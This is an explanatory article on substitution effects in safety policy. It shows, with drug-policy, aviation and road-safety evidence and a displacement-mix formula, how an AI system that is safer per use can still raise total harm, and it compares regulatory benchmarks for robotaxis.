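# Substitution effects when judging whether a deployed AI system reduces harm

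## Harm per use and total harm

In the study of safety, substitution effects are changes in harm that occur because people who take up one product or activity give up another. They matter when judging whether an AI system reduces harm once the public can use it. A driverless taxi or a medical chatbot may cause less harm per use than the activity people usually compare it with. Total harm may still rise, because many of its users would otherwise have done something safer or nothing at all. The basic ideas come from earlier work in transport safety and drug policy.

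### Child seats on aircraft

US airlines have long let children under two fly free on an adult's lap. An approved child seat protects an infant better in a crash, and in 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning to require one. But parents would then have to buy the infant a ticket, and some would drive instead. Over most distances that families fly, driving is more dangerous than flying.

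*Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) compares the two effects. Children under two boarded US flights about 6.5 million times a year, and passengers of all ages died at a rate of 27.7 per 100 million boardings. About 30 percent of those deaths happened in crashes that someone survived, the only crashes where a seat could help. The researchers assumed that in such a crash, an infant in a seat has half the average passenger's risk of death, and an infant on a lap has two and a half times the risk of an infant in a seat. These figures imply that seats would prevent about 0.4 infant deaths per year nationwide. The estimate ranged from 0.05 under the least favorable assumptions to 1.6 under the most favorable.

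A small increase in driving would cancel a benefit of that size. Newman and colleagues assumed that each flight a family gave up would add 300 miles of driving, and that sober parents of about 30, often on rural interstates, would face only 30 percent of the average risk per mile. On those figures, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented once 5.4 percent of families switched to driving, or about one family for every eighteen infants still flying. The threshold rises to about 13 percent if the average drive is 200 miles, but falls to about 1 percent if the parents drive no more safely than the national average. The researchers settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent and thought a threshold above 15 percent unlikely. For flights shorter than 135 miles, they estimated that driving would be safer.

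Most of the dispute was about how many families would switch from flying to driving, which nobody had measured. Newman and colleagues did not try to estimate it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had put it at about 20 percent in 1995, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, considered that too high. The American Academy of Pediatrics, in *Restraint use on aircraft* (2001), recommended a mandatory rule and dismissed the concern about driving for lack of data. By 2011, when it published *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs*, the FAA opposed the rule. It assumed that a 45 percent rise in the average family's fare would shift a third of trips under 500 miles to driving, but only 5 percent of trips between 1,000 and 1,500 miles. Overall, it estimated that 14 percent of families would drive instead, causing 72 additional deaths over ten years. These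 diversion rates are judgments, and the FAA conceded that no one had firmly established how much price affects the choice between flying and driving. Its conclusion would hold even if the rates were much too high, because it expected the rule to save at most one infant every ten to fifteen years.

Supporters of the rule gave little weight to the deaths on the road, and *Hearts and Minds and Child Restraints in Airplanes* (Bishai, 2003), an editorial on the study, pointed to a difference in visibility. An infant who dies on a lap in a plane crash has a name and a photograph, and anyone can see what would have saved the child. Investigators of a highway crash cannot tell that a cheaper fare would have put the family on a plane. The problem is general, since a list of accidents involving the safer product will never include the accidents of people who turned to an alternative because of it.

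The extra deaths in this case come from the fare, which leads some families to drive instead of fly. The FAA had also modeled a policy that let families reserve the adjacent seat free for an infant whenever the flight had room, and found it far better than a mandate. This policy protects the infant without giving the parents a new reason to drive.

### Three factors in total harm

Drug policy supplied the general form of the problem. Opponents of legalization warn that more people will take drugs, and supporters reply that each dose will do less damage. Both may be right. Total harm is the average harm per dose times the number of doses, as MacCoun (2011), in *Comments on "Rethinking America's Illegal Drug Policy"*, explains, so it could then move in either direction. Robert MacCoun, a professor of law and public policy, and the drug-policy researcher Peter Reuter had written the relation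 out in 2001. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco, gives it in this form:

Total harm = harmfulness per use × intensity per user × prevalence of use

Harmfulness per use, or per-use harm, is the expected harm of one use of a product or activity. Intensity is how much or how often each user uses it, and prevalence is how many people use it. Intensity times prevalence is the number of uses.

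Specialists sometimes confuse harm per user with total harm to society. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, criticize a prominent ranking by David Nutt and colleagues that scored tobacco at 26 and the drug GHB at 19. The ranking treated the two as equally harmful to the individual user. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users, so few people would believe that tobacco does only a third more harm to the country.

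Policy can target each factor separately. In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), MacCoun distinguished prevalence reduction, which discourages people from engaging in a behavior at all, from quantity reduction, which encourages them to do it less. Harm reduction makes each occasion less damaging without trying to discourage the behavior, as when a needle exchange gives clean equipment to people who inject drugs. In *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (2008), MacCoun and Martin call a fall in the average harm per dose "micro" harm reduction and a fall in harm to society as a whole "macro" harm reduction. They argue that policy evaluations should consider all three factors, because improving one can worsen another. A campaign for moderate drinking may weaken some people's resolve to abstain, and a safer way of taking a drug may attract new users.

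The factors in this multiplication can affect one another. The National Academies' chapter describes several ways in which a drop in harmfulness can affect the amount of use. If people come to believe that a new cigarette is less toxic, teenagers may start smoking, current smokers may smoke more or lose a reason to quit, and former smokers may relapse. Caulkins and colleagues add that, at least in theory, a drug that becomes more dangerous may deter so many people that total harm falls.

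The size of these responses differs from field to field and has to be measured. A review of sex education cited by the National Academies covered eleven studies of whether such programs led teenagers to have sex more often, and none found a significant increase. By contrast, MacCoun reports that after retail cannabis coffee shops multiplied in the Netherlands, the share of people who had used cannabis in the past month rose from 8.5 percent in 1984 to 11.5 percent in 1992. MacCoun and Reuter attribute the rise to aggressive commercialization. That is about 35 percent more users, enough to cancel a 26 percent fall in harm per user. The increase did not last, and by 2005 Dutch use was below that of Spain, England, Italy and France.

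The identity covers one product at a time, so it is less useful when people can choose among several. A heroin user who switches to methadone adds to the harm from methadone and reduces the harm from heroin. Caulkins and colleagues argue that governments cannot sensibly regulate each drug alone, because changing the availability of one can raise or lower demand for others. In such cases, total harm has to be the sum, over the product and all its alternatives, of harm per use multiplied by the number of uses.

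### Where the users come from

Suppose a town opens a supervised swimming pool. The pool's per-use harm is the expected injury from one swim there.

A comparator is the alternative someone judges that figure against. The pool will look very safe if the mayor compares it with the river, where swimmers face currents and have no lifeguard, but slightly dangerous if a skeptic compares it with the older pool in the next town, which has more staff. Both comparisons can be accurate, but neither shows whether swimming injuries rose or fell after the pool opened.

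To tell whether the pool lowers total harm, the town needs to know the displacement mix, which is the share of the pool's uses that would otherwise have gone to each alternative, including doing nothing. Of every hundred swims, 20 might replace a swim in the river, 50 a swim in the next town and 30 an evening at home. The displaced harm is the average harm of these alternatives, weighted by their shares. The pool lowers total harm only if its own harm per use is below that average.

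The 30 swims that replace an evening at home are induced use, meaning they would not have happened in any form without the new pool. Almost all of their harm is additional, because an evening at home carries little risk of injury. But 30 people also had a swim they wanted, which a count of injuries leaves out, and a town might reasonably accept a little more harm in exchange.

The airline rule also has a displacement mix. The FAA expected some families to buy the extra ticket, some to cancel the trip and some to drive. Flying, the safer activity, loses users under the rule, whereas a new pool or AI system gains them, but harm is calculated the same way.

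### When the same users take less care

Unlike substitution and induced use, which change how many times people do each thing, risk compensation changes how they do it. People who feel better protected behave less carefully. At the pool, parents who trust the lifeguard may watch their children less closely. The harm per swim is then higher than one would expect from the safety equipment alone, even though the number of swims is the same and nobody has come from anywhere else.

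The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with *Effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), a study of car-safety rules in the United States. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the devices the law required. Peltzman argued that these studies ignored the safety features buyers would have wanted anyway and how drivers responded to the devices. In his view, these two factors offset the gain almost completely, so regulation had not reduced deaths. The data suggested that the rules saved some vehicle occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths.

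Later researchers mostly found a smaller offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some change in driving, but the direct effect of the devices was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset. By contrast, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the extra safety to drive faster.

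Police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) object that researchers who rely on these reports have no data on drivers who avoided a crash. Researchers cannot use such data to separate the effect of a device from the effect of how drivers respond to it.

The kind of device probably matters too. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, whom the National Academies quote, expected better brakes to lead to higher speeds and closer following because drivers can feel the difference. He knew of no measured response to devices that were largely invisible to the user or worked only once a crash was under way. That fits poorly with the 2006 result on airbags. Still, the evidence on cars seems to fit a partial offset best. The National Academies also conclude that people drive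 faster in safer cars but that fewer of them die.

Some behavior fits more than one of these categories. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used location data from smart devices to compare American behavior before and after orders to wear masks. People under the orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often. The researchers call this risk compensation, and could not tell whether transmission rose or fell overall. An additional restaurant meal is also induced use in the sense above, whereas sitting closer to strangers at a meal one would have eaten out anyway is only risk compensation.

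If researchers observe real users for long enough, any loss of care will show up in the per-use harm they record. To learn anything about substitution or induced use, they also need to find out what those people would otherwise have done.

Safety tests of AI systems usually measure only harm per use, because a developer can measure it before release by giving a model a fixed set of prompts and counting the harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) accordingly starts from a harm rate and a sample size to work out what such a test can establish. Testing at that stage leaves out the users and their alternatives. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) similarly criticizes most current evaluations for examining isolated prompts and responses without the setting in which people will use the system.

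## The condition under which a safer system raises total harm

Total harm falls only if *a*, the harm of a single use of an AI system, is below a threshold that a short calculation gives exactly.

### The displacement condition

Suppose people use the system N times in a year. Without it, a share d₁ of those uses would have gone to an alternative with harm h₁ per use, a share d₂ to another with harm h₂, and so on. In the remaining share, n, people would have done nothing, which may also cause harm, h₀. These shares add up to one and are called the displacement mix.

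With the system, the N uses cause a harm of N × a. Without it, the same people would have incurred N × (d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … + nh₀). Everyone else behaves the same way in both cases, so their harm cancels out. Subtracting the second amount from the first and dividing by N gives:

Change in harm per use = a − (Σ dⱼhⱼ + nh₀)

The part in brackets is the displaced harm. Total harm falls if *a* is below it and rises if *a* is above it. For a given mix, the number of uses affects only the size of the change.

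Suppose, with invented numbers for the town swimming pool, that a swim in the river has a harm of 1, a swim in the next town's pool 0.05 and an evening at home 0. With the same displacement mix as before, each swim in the new pool displaces an average harm of 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.225. If the new pool has a harm of 0.3 per swim, it raises total harm even though it is 70 percent safer than the river. At 0.2 per swim, it lowers total harm slightly.

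Economists use the same weighted average to judge public programs. The modest results of a randomized trial of Head Start, a large US preschool program for poor children, partly reflected how good the alternatives were, though many people read them as proof that the program did not work. Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, found that 34 percent of the children who enrolled because the trial offered them a place would otherwise have gone to another preschool, and the rest would have stayed at home. The program's average effect is therefore 0.34 times its gain over other preschools plus 0.66 times its gain over home care. Kline and Walters estimated that Head Start raised test scores a lot compared with home care and only a little compared with other preschools.

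They also note that a government deciding whether to offer more places needs only the average gain, not the gain over each alternative, as long as the new children come from the same mix of alternatives as the current ones. That mix can change as a program or product spreads. If the first users of an AI system switch from a dangerous alternative and later users switch from a safe one, the system may have reduced total harm so far even though each further use adds to it.

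### The break-even share

The case with two alternatives is the easiest to solve. Set the harm of the risky one to 1 and the harm of the safe one to *s*, and let *r* be the share of uses that come from the risky one. The displaced harm is r + (1 − r)s. Setting this equal to *a* and solving for *r* gives the break-even share, the smallest share of uses that must come from the riskier alternative for total harm not to rise:

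Break-even share = (a − s) / (1 − s)

Each use drawn from the risky alternative reduces total harm by 1 − a, and each use drawn from the safe one increases it by a − s. At the break-even share, the total reduction equals the total increase.

Suppose *s* is 0.05. A system 20 percent safer than the risky alternative has an *a* of 0.8. It reduces harm by 0.2 each time it replaces the risky alternative and increases harm by 0.75 each time it replaces the safe one, so about 79 percent or more of its uses must replace the risky alternative to keep total harm from rising. For a system 80 percent safer, the reduction is 0.8 and the increase is 0.15, so the threshold falls to about 16 percent.

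The table gives results for five invented systems, again with *s* at 0.05. Its last column assumes that the other users would have done nothing and come to no harm, a case derived below.

| Harm per use (a) | Saved per risky use replaced | Added per safe use replaced | Break-even share | Induced uses tolerable per risky use replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 89% | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 79% | 0.25 |
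| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 47% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 16% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5% | 9 |

Suppose that 1,000 uses of either system come half from each alternative. Without the system, those uses would have caused 500 × 1 + 500 × 0.05, or 525 units of harm. Both systems are safer than the risky alternative, but the one with an *a* of 0.8 causes 800 units, an increase of 52 percent, while the one with an *a* of 0.2 causes 200, a decrease of 62 percent.

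If the safe alternative is almost harmless, the break-even share is close to *a*. A system 30 percent safer than the risky alternative then breaks even when about 70 percent of its uses replace that alternative. A system that is safer than every alternative, including doing nothing, cannot raise total harm through substitution.

### How much induced use a safer system can absorb

Now suppose that the other users would have done nothing, and that doing nothing is harmless. For each use that replaces the risky alternative, let there be *k* induced uses. Together these 1 + k uses cause a harm of (1 + k)a, in place of a harm of 1. Total harm does not rise as long as:

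k ≤ (1 − a) / a

For a system 20 percent safer than the risky alternative, the limit is 0.25, or one induced use for every four that replace that alternative. For a system 80 percent safer, the limit is 4.

Tobacco researchers have calculated such a limit from real data. Snus is a Swedish smokeless tobacco that is much less harmful than cigarettes, and Australia banned its sale in 1991. Critics feared that snus would attract people who would never have smoked. In *Assessment of Swedish snus for tobacco harm reduction*, Gartner, Hall and colleagues (2007) used Australian death rates to estimate how many years of healthy life each habit takes away. A 35-year-old man would lose an estimated 5.02 years if he keeps smoking and 0.28 years if he uses snus and has never smoked. Each new user who takes snus instead of cigarettes therefore saves 4.74 years, and each one who would have stayed off tobacco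 loses 0.28. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 17, so snus would do net harm among men only if it attracted more than about 17 users who would have stayed off tobacco for each one who would have smoked. Gartner and colleagues report this limit as 17 for men and 20 for women.

The same method works when the safer alternative carries some harm, as it does for a smoker who was about to quit. A man who quits at 35 still loses 0.37 years, and one who switches to snus at that age loses 0.63. The limit is (5.02 − 0.63) / (0.63 − 0.37), again about 17. The limit depends on who switches, and the same calculation with the researchers' figures for men of 50 gives only about 10.

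A limit this high is hard to reach in practice. *The greater use of flavoured snus among ever-smokers versus never-smokers in Norway* (2020) reports a survey that included 1,448 daily snus users who had never smoked. Even if none of them would otherwise have used tobacco, at the Australian limits of 14 to 25, some 60 to 100 smokers switching to snus would offset the harm to them. The same survey included 3,852 daily smokers who had never tried snus.

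The estimate has two weak points. The relative risks of snus came from a panel of experts, and the model leaves out people who start with snus and go on to cigarettes. The evidence on that route is mixed. Gartner and colleagues report that in the United States more people move from smokeless tobacco to smoking than the other way, while in Sweden most of the movement is from smoking to snus. If many new users did move on to cigarettes, the harm of taking up snus would be well above 0.28 years and the limit would fall.

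### The reversal argument

The argument that a safer AI system will nonetheless raise total harm rests on several premises:

1. There is an alternative safer than the system.
2. Users give up that alternative for the system.
3. People who come from the riskier alternative faced its average risk.
4. People who would have done nothing would have come to no harm.
5. The alternatives stay as good and as available after some of their users leave.

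Total harm rises if all of these premises hold and the share of uses that come from the riskier alternative is below the break-even share. Some failures of the premises weaken the argument, but others make a reversal more likely.

### Whether a safer alternative exists

For a taxi service, the obvious safer alternative is the bus. Morency, Strauss and colleagues (2018), in *Traveling by Bus Instead of Car on Urban Major Roads*, compared car and bus travel on ten bus routes in Montreal, counting injured pedestrians and cyclists as well as passengers. Cars caused 5.1 severe or fatal injuries per 100 million passenger-kilometers, and buses caused 1.0. If the injury rate for cars is set to 1, the rate for buses, *s*, is about 0.2.

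Other studies that Morency and colleagues cite give very different ratios. One found that car occupants in the United States died at 66 times the rate of bus occupants per passenger-mile, which makes *s* 0.015. In Norway, the ratio for nonfatal injuries was only 4.3 per kilometer, which makes *s* 0.23. For a system 20 percent safer than a car, the break-even share is between 74 and 80 percent across these values of *s*. The difference is much larger for a system 80 percent safer than a car. With the American figure, about 19 percent of its users must come from cars for it to break even. With the Norwegian figure, the system is safer than the bus, so no mix of bus and car users could make it raise total harm.

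In some places the bus may not be the safer alternative. *Modelling of road traffic fatalities in India* (2018) compares commuting and road deaths across Indian states. States with more travel by bus, car or motorized two-wheeler tended to have more deaths, after allowing for factors such as population density, and states with more walking, cycling or travel by auto-rickshaw tended to have fewer. This comparison cannot establish that the buses caused the deaths, but a ratio from Montreal would still be a poor guide to a new taxi service in Delhi.

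A system can raise total harm even if it has no safe competitor. Staying at home may be safer than any trip, and if it is, the extra trips people take because the system is available can be enough to raise the total.

### Whether users give it up

A new product may add to an older one without replacing it. In April 2026, Gallup reported that among Americans who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 59 percent used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56 percent for research afterward.

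When someone asks a chatbot and then sees the doctor anyway, the visit happens with or without the chatbot, so the comparison should count only how the chatbot changes the visit and the time before it. The chatbot may reduce harm, because a patient who arrives with better questions may get better care. It adds harm if a falsely reassuring answer delays the visit by a week. Either way, a test of the chatbot alone would misjudge its effect, because the doctor has a chance to correct a wrong answer before the patient acts on it.

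Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* cites a March 2026 poll in which about 42 percent of those who had used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a professional. AI replaced a visit only for those who would otherwise have gone to a doctor, and some of the 42 percent had a minor complaint and would have stayed home anyway.

### Who switches

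The calculation so far gives every use of the risky alternative its average harm of 1, but the uses that the system replaces may not be average. If their harm is *m*, the break-even share becomes (a − s) / (m − s), as long as *m* is larger than *a*. If *m* is 2, a system with an *a* of 0.8 breaks even when 38 percent of its uses come from the risky alternative, instead of 79 percent.

A drunk driver who takes a taxi home avoids a drive far more dangerous than average, so a taxi service popular outside bars may reduce deaths even if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus. But if the most reckless drivers are the last to give up driving, the trips that a safer service replaces will have been safer than average. The National Academies quote a study of seat-belt laws which suggests that unsafe drivers may be the least likely to change their habits when such a law takes effect.

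Ordinary groups of drivers can differ enough in the danger they pose to affect whether a safer system reduces harm. *How does mode of travel affect risks posed to other road users?* (Aldred, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) counts the deaths of other road users in English collisions. Cars and taxis caused 3.25 such deaths per billion kilometers. The rate was 3.93 for male drivers and 2.01 for female drivers, which is 62 percent of the average. By this measure, a system 20 percent safer than the average driver is more dangerous than the average female driver. If it replaced only women's driving, these deaths would increase even if none of its users switched from the bus.

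The break-even share also depends on the kind of trip replaced. According to *Do the Health Benefits of Cycling Outweigh the Risks?* (2010), 25 percent of the kilometers driven in Europe are on motorways, but only 8 percent of traffic deaths happen there. The risk per kilometer on other roads is therefore nearly a quarter above the average. A city taxi service mostly replaces trips on those other roads, so the average for all driving understates the harm the service displaces. With *m* at 1.23, the break-even share for the system 20 percent safer than driving falls from 79 to about 64 percent. The figure for *a* must also come from the same kind of trip. A taxi fleet's record on quiet streets in good weather does not measure its harm on the trips it will replace later.

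### When doing nothing is harmful

Staying home instead of taking a trip carries little risk, as does never starting to smoke, but leaving an illness untreated can be the most dangerous choice. Methadone is addictive, but the National Academies report that heroin users who take it die at a much lower rate than those who go untreated. A clinic that attracted only people with no other treatment would increase methadone use but still reduce deaths.

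With a harm of h₀ for doing nothing, the tolerable number of induced uses per risky use replaced becomes:

k = (1 − a) / (a − h₀)

This holds while h₀ is below *a*. For a system with an *a* of 0.8, the limit is 0.25 if doing nothing is harmless, 1 if h₀ is 0.6 and 4 if h₀ is 0.75. These invented values illustrate how quickly the limit grows as h₀ approaches *a*. If h₀ is above *a*, there is no limit, because every induced use lowers total harm.

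For some users of medical chatbots, the alternative appears to be no care. In the Gallup survey, 14 percent of recent users said they had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, and 16 percent because they could not reach a provider. In a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health-policy organization, 19 percent said the cost of care was a major reason for using AI, and 18 percent said the same of lacking a regular provider.

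These people would not necessarily have come to harm without the chatbot. Most colds get better on their own, so h₀ is close to zero for people who have one. It may be very high for a person with chest pain who cannot afford a doctor. An average over both groups could hide that the chatbot helps one and slightly harms the other. A high h₀ does not guarantee a benefit either, because *a* may be just as high if the chatbot tells the person with chest pain to wait.

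### What happens to the alternatives

The basic condition assumes that everyone who stays with an alternative is as safe as before. Kline and Walters consider one way this can fail. Some preschools that compete with Head Start have more applicants than places, so when a child leaves one for Head Start, another child can take the open place, moving from home care, and also benefit.

The same thing could happen with a telephone line on which nurses give medical advice. Suppose the line is always busy, and a caller leaves it for a chatbot. If the harm is *s* per call to the nurses and *a* per use of the chatbot, the caller's harm rises by *a* − *s*. The freed place goes to someone who could not get through before and whose harm was *q*, so that person's harm changes by *s* − *q*. The total change is *a* − *q*, which does not depend on the harm of the nurse line. The chatbot has in effect displaced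 whatever the people in the queue were doing. With invented values of 0.8 for *a*, 0.05 for *s* and 0.9 for *q*, total harm falls by 0.1 per use, although the caller who left is worse off by 0.75.

Alternatives can also get worse as they lose users. A bus company with fewer passengers may cut its service, or a clinic may close. In the earlier example, where 1,000 uses came half from each alternative, a system with an *a* of 0.2 lowered total harm by 325 units. Suppose that another 10,000 uses of the safe alternative continue, and that service cuts raise their harm from 0.05 to 0.09 per use. This adds 400 units, so total harm rises by 75 units instead of falling. The calculation has to include those 10,000 uses, even though they were never replaced by the new system.

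Cycling may work this way. *The role of safety in modal choice and shift* (2023) cites a finding that crashes per head tend to decline as more people walk and cycle. If drivers take more care where they expect cyclists, a service that draws people away from cycling puts the remaining cyclists in more danger. But people who walk or cycle also tend to travel fewer miles, which could explain the decline without any change in risk per mile.

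### The unit of comparison

Harm per use depends on what counts as one use. The calculation assumes that one use of the system replaces one use of something else, so the right unit is one that makes this true.

Miles often fail the test. Suppose that a robotaxi causes 0.8 times as much harm per mile as a private car but drives 1.4 miles for every mile that a passenger rides, because it also drives empty on the way to pickups and while waiting for them. Its harm per passenger-mile is then 0.8 × 1.4, or 1.12 times the car's, even though it is safer per mile driven. A robotaxi with 0.2 times the car's harm per mile would still cause much less harm per passenger-mile, at 0.28, although the empty miles would raise its break-even share from 16 to 24 percent. These numbers are invented, and a later section gives the measured ones.

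Comparing risk per trip can also give a different answer from comparing it per kilometer, because people choose different destinations depending on how they travel. *Do the Health Benefits of Cycling Outweigh the Risks?* reports that in the Netherlands in 2008, about 5.5 times as many people died per kilometer on a bicycle as in a car. *The role of safety in modal choice and shift* cites French figures that put a cyclist's risk of death per trip at only about 1.5 times a car occupant's. The countries differ, but bicycle trips are also shorter than car trips. Someone who stops cycling to a nearby shop and drives to a distant one instead makes the same number of trips but travels farther.

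For advice, the natural unit for measuring harm is often the whole episode. A patient may ask a chatbot ten questions about one illness that would otherwise have led to a single appointment. If each answer carried a quarter of the appointment's harm, and the harms added up, the chatbot would be safer per request but two and a half times as harmful per illness. A later answer may correct an earlier one, however, so it is better to record how the illness turned out than to multiply the harm per answer by the number of answers. Gartner and colleagues used a still larger unit, the rest of a person's life, which accounts for both how much tobacco the person uses and how harmful each use is.

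### Harm to bystanders

A vehicle can protect its passengers while endangering other road users. In the English data of Aldred and colleagues, buses caused 19.2 deaths among other road users per billion vehicle-kilometers, nearly six times the rate for cars and taxis. But the average bus carried 12.5 people and the average car 1.6, so the rates per billion person-kilometers were comparable, at about 1.5 deaths for buses and 2.0 for cars. Someone who looked only at vehicle-kilometers would conclude that moving people from buses to cars protects pedestrians.

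Leaving out bystanders would also have changed the answer in Montreal, where no bus passenger died on the ten routes over the decade. Counting only passenger deaths puts *s* at zero, but buses also killed four pedestrians. With everyone included, the rate was 0.16 deaths per 100 million passenger-kilometers for buses and 0.57 for cars, so *s* is about 0.28, though four deaths are too few to estimate it precisely. Suppose that a new service is 80 percent safer than the car by either measure. If only passengers are counted, at least 20 percent of its users must come from cars to avoid raising total deaths. If all deaths are counted, the service is safer than the bus and doesn't need any users to come from cars.

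## Choosing what to compare the system with

Evaluators seldom know what a system's users would otherwise have used, so they usually compare the system with a single alternative. Each of the five main comparators helps answer a different question. The table uses an invented driverless taxi service that causes 0.3 units of harm per trip, where a trip with an average driver causes 1.

| Comparator | Question it answers | Harm per trip | Service at 0.3 |
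|---|---|---|---|
| Average current performer (the average driver) | Is it safer than the activity as people do it now? | 1 | Passes |
| Competent professional (a careful taxi driver) | Is it as safe as someone we would trust with the job? | 0.5 | Passes |
| Best option available to the user (here, the bus) | Is it this person's safest choice? | 0.1 | Fails |
| Existing tools (an older driverless service) | Does it add risk to what is already on offer? | 0.25 | Fails |
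| Full displacement mix | Does total harm fall? | 0.405 | Passes |

The last figure assumes that 20 percent of passengers would otherwise have driven, 30 percent would have taken a taxi, 10 percent the older driverless service and 30 percent the bus. The other 10 percent would have stayed home at no risk. With that mix, the service lowers total harm, although it is more dangerous than the bus. In a second city, 5 percent of passengers might otherwise have driven, 15 percent taken a taxi, 10 percent the older service and 50 percent the bus, while 20 percent would have stayed home. The displaced harm there is 0.2, so the same service raises total harm, even though the first four rows are identical in both cities.

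Those four comparators are still useful. An agency that licenses taxi drivers may reasonably ask whether a machine drives as well as those drivers. A passenger deciding how to get home needs to know the safest option at that hour. After the last bus has left, that may be a taxi at 0.5, and the driverless service passes when compared with it.

### A positive balance of risks

*Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister, sets out twenty rules. Under the second, a government can justify licensing automated systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission also calls a positive balance of risks. If the balance is positive, the risks that technology cannot remove are no reason to keep the vehicles off the road.

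The rule does not specify which human drivers it means, and later writers have read it differently. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), people usually take it to require a lower death rate than comparable human-driven vehicles have, though a regulator could count only unimpaired drivers. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) compares the system with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. A new car with modern brakes and airbags protects people better than the average car on the road, so a system could pass under one reading and fail under another. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues against using the balance as the only criterion, largely because a comparable human baseline is hard to establish.

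All these readings compare driving with driving, so they leave out passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed home. A balance can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. The commission recognized this when it discussed unavoidable crashes. It thought that programming a car to minimize the number of victims could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk equally.

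### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain chose a stricter standard than the average driver. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make road safety in Great Britain better because of them "than it would otherwise be". Careful and competent driving is already a legal benchmark for people, according to the Department for Transport's *public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

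The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains the government's draft principles. BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, expected a final version to go before Parliament in 2027. The standard in the draft is a careful and competent driver, and no higher. The department considers this more demanding than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. Britain's law commissions had earlier consulted on this standard and two others: a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and one who is safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

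Some respondents to a later consultation thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for a machine. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured, and that asking for one would delay vehicles that might save lives. The point about delay is a substitution argument, because people go on driving ordinary cars while they wait. Waiting leads to more deaths only if the new vehicles would have replaced something more dangerous.

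The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to produce significant results, some police forces have had trouble recording crashes, and crashes can be counted only after a vehicle is on the road. Assessors would instead look for behavior such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. If a developer does compare its vehicle with human drivers, under the draft the data should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

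The act's two outcomes call for different comparators. Comparing the vehicle with a careful driver tests how well it drives, but whether the roads are safer than they would otherwise have been depends on everything the vehicles displace. The department expects the second outcome to follow from the first. That is a fair assumption if automated cars mostly replace average drivers, but not if most of their passengers would have taken the bus. The act requires a yearly report on how the vehicles perform, and under the draft this monitoring will cover both outcomes. To judge the second outcome properly, the government would have to find out how passengers would otherwise have traveled.

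### Why Waymo uses all human drivers

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, compares its crash rate with that of all human drivers in the areas where it operates. It adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day.

The company's main reason is that this comparison measures its effect on the status quo. It points out that researchers ask the same question of other vehicle technologies, such as electronic stability control. The analogy is limited because a car with stability control makes the same trips, usually with the same driver, so a lower crash rate translates directly into less harm. A robotaxi trip may instead replace a bus ride or a ride with a professional driver, or it may be one the passenger would not otherwise have made. Anthony Perez, a Waymo policy manager, told Streetsblog (2026) that the company hopes to draw people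 out of their personal vehicles. The more it succeeds, the better its benchmark will fit, but researchers would have to check how passengers would otherwise have traveled.

Waymo's other, stronger reason is a lack of data. The company accepts that a comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers could be informative, but it knows of no public source that gives both their crashes and their mileage across a wide range of outcomes. A comparison with unimpaired drivers has the same problem, because nobody has a good local estimate of how many miles people drive drunk or sober.

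Private data can sometimes fill the gap. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that Cruise, another robotaxi company, compared its first million miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. Waymo has used stricter comparators in other work. It has tested its collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, and the insurer Swiss Re has compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving the latest cars.

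### New York's for-hire drivers

In July 2026, the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo's robotaxis with professional drivers. Open Plans' announcement, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, argued that taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers were the more accurate benchmark because robotaxis would replace them. It described these drivers as 14 times safer than the average driver in the city. In the study, Waymo's cars across the country had about 67 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's for-hire fleet, but their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 1.5 times the fleet's.

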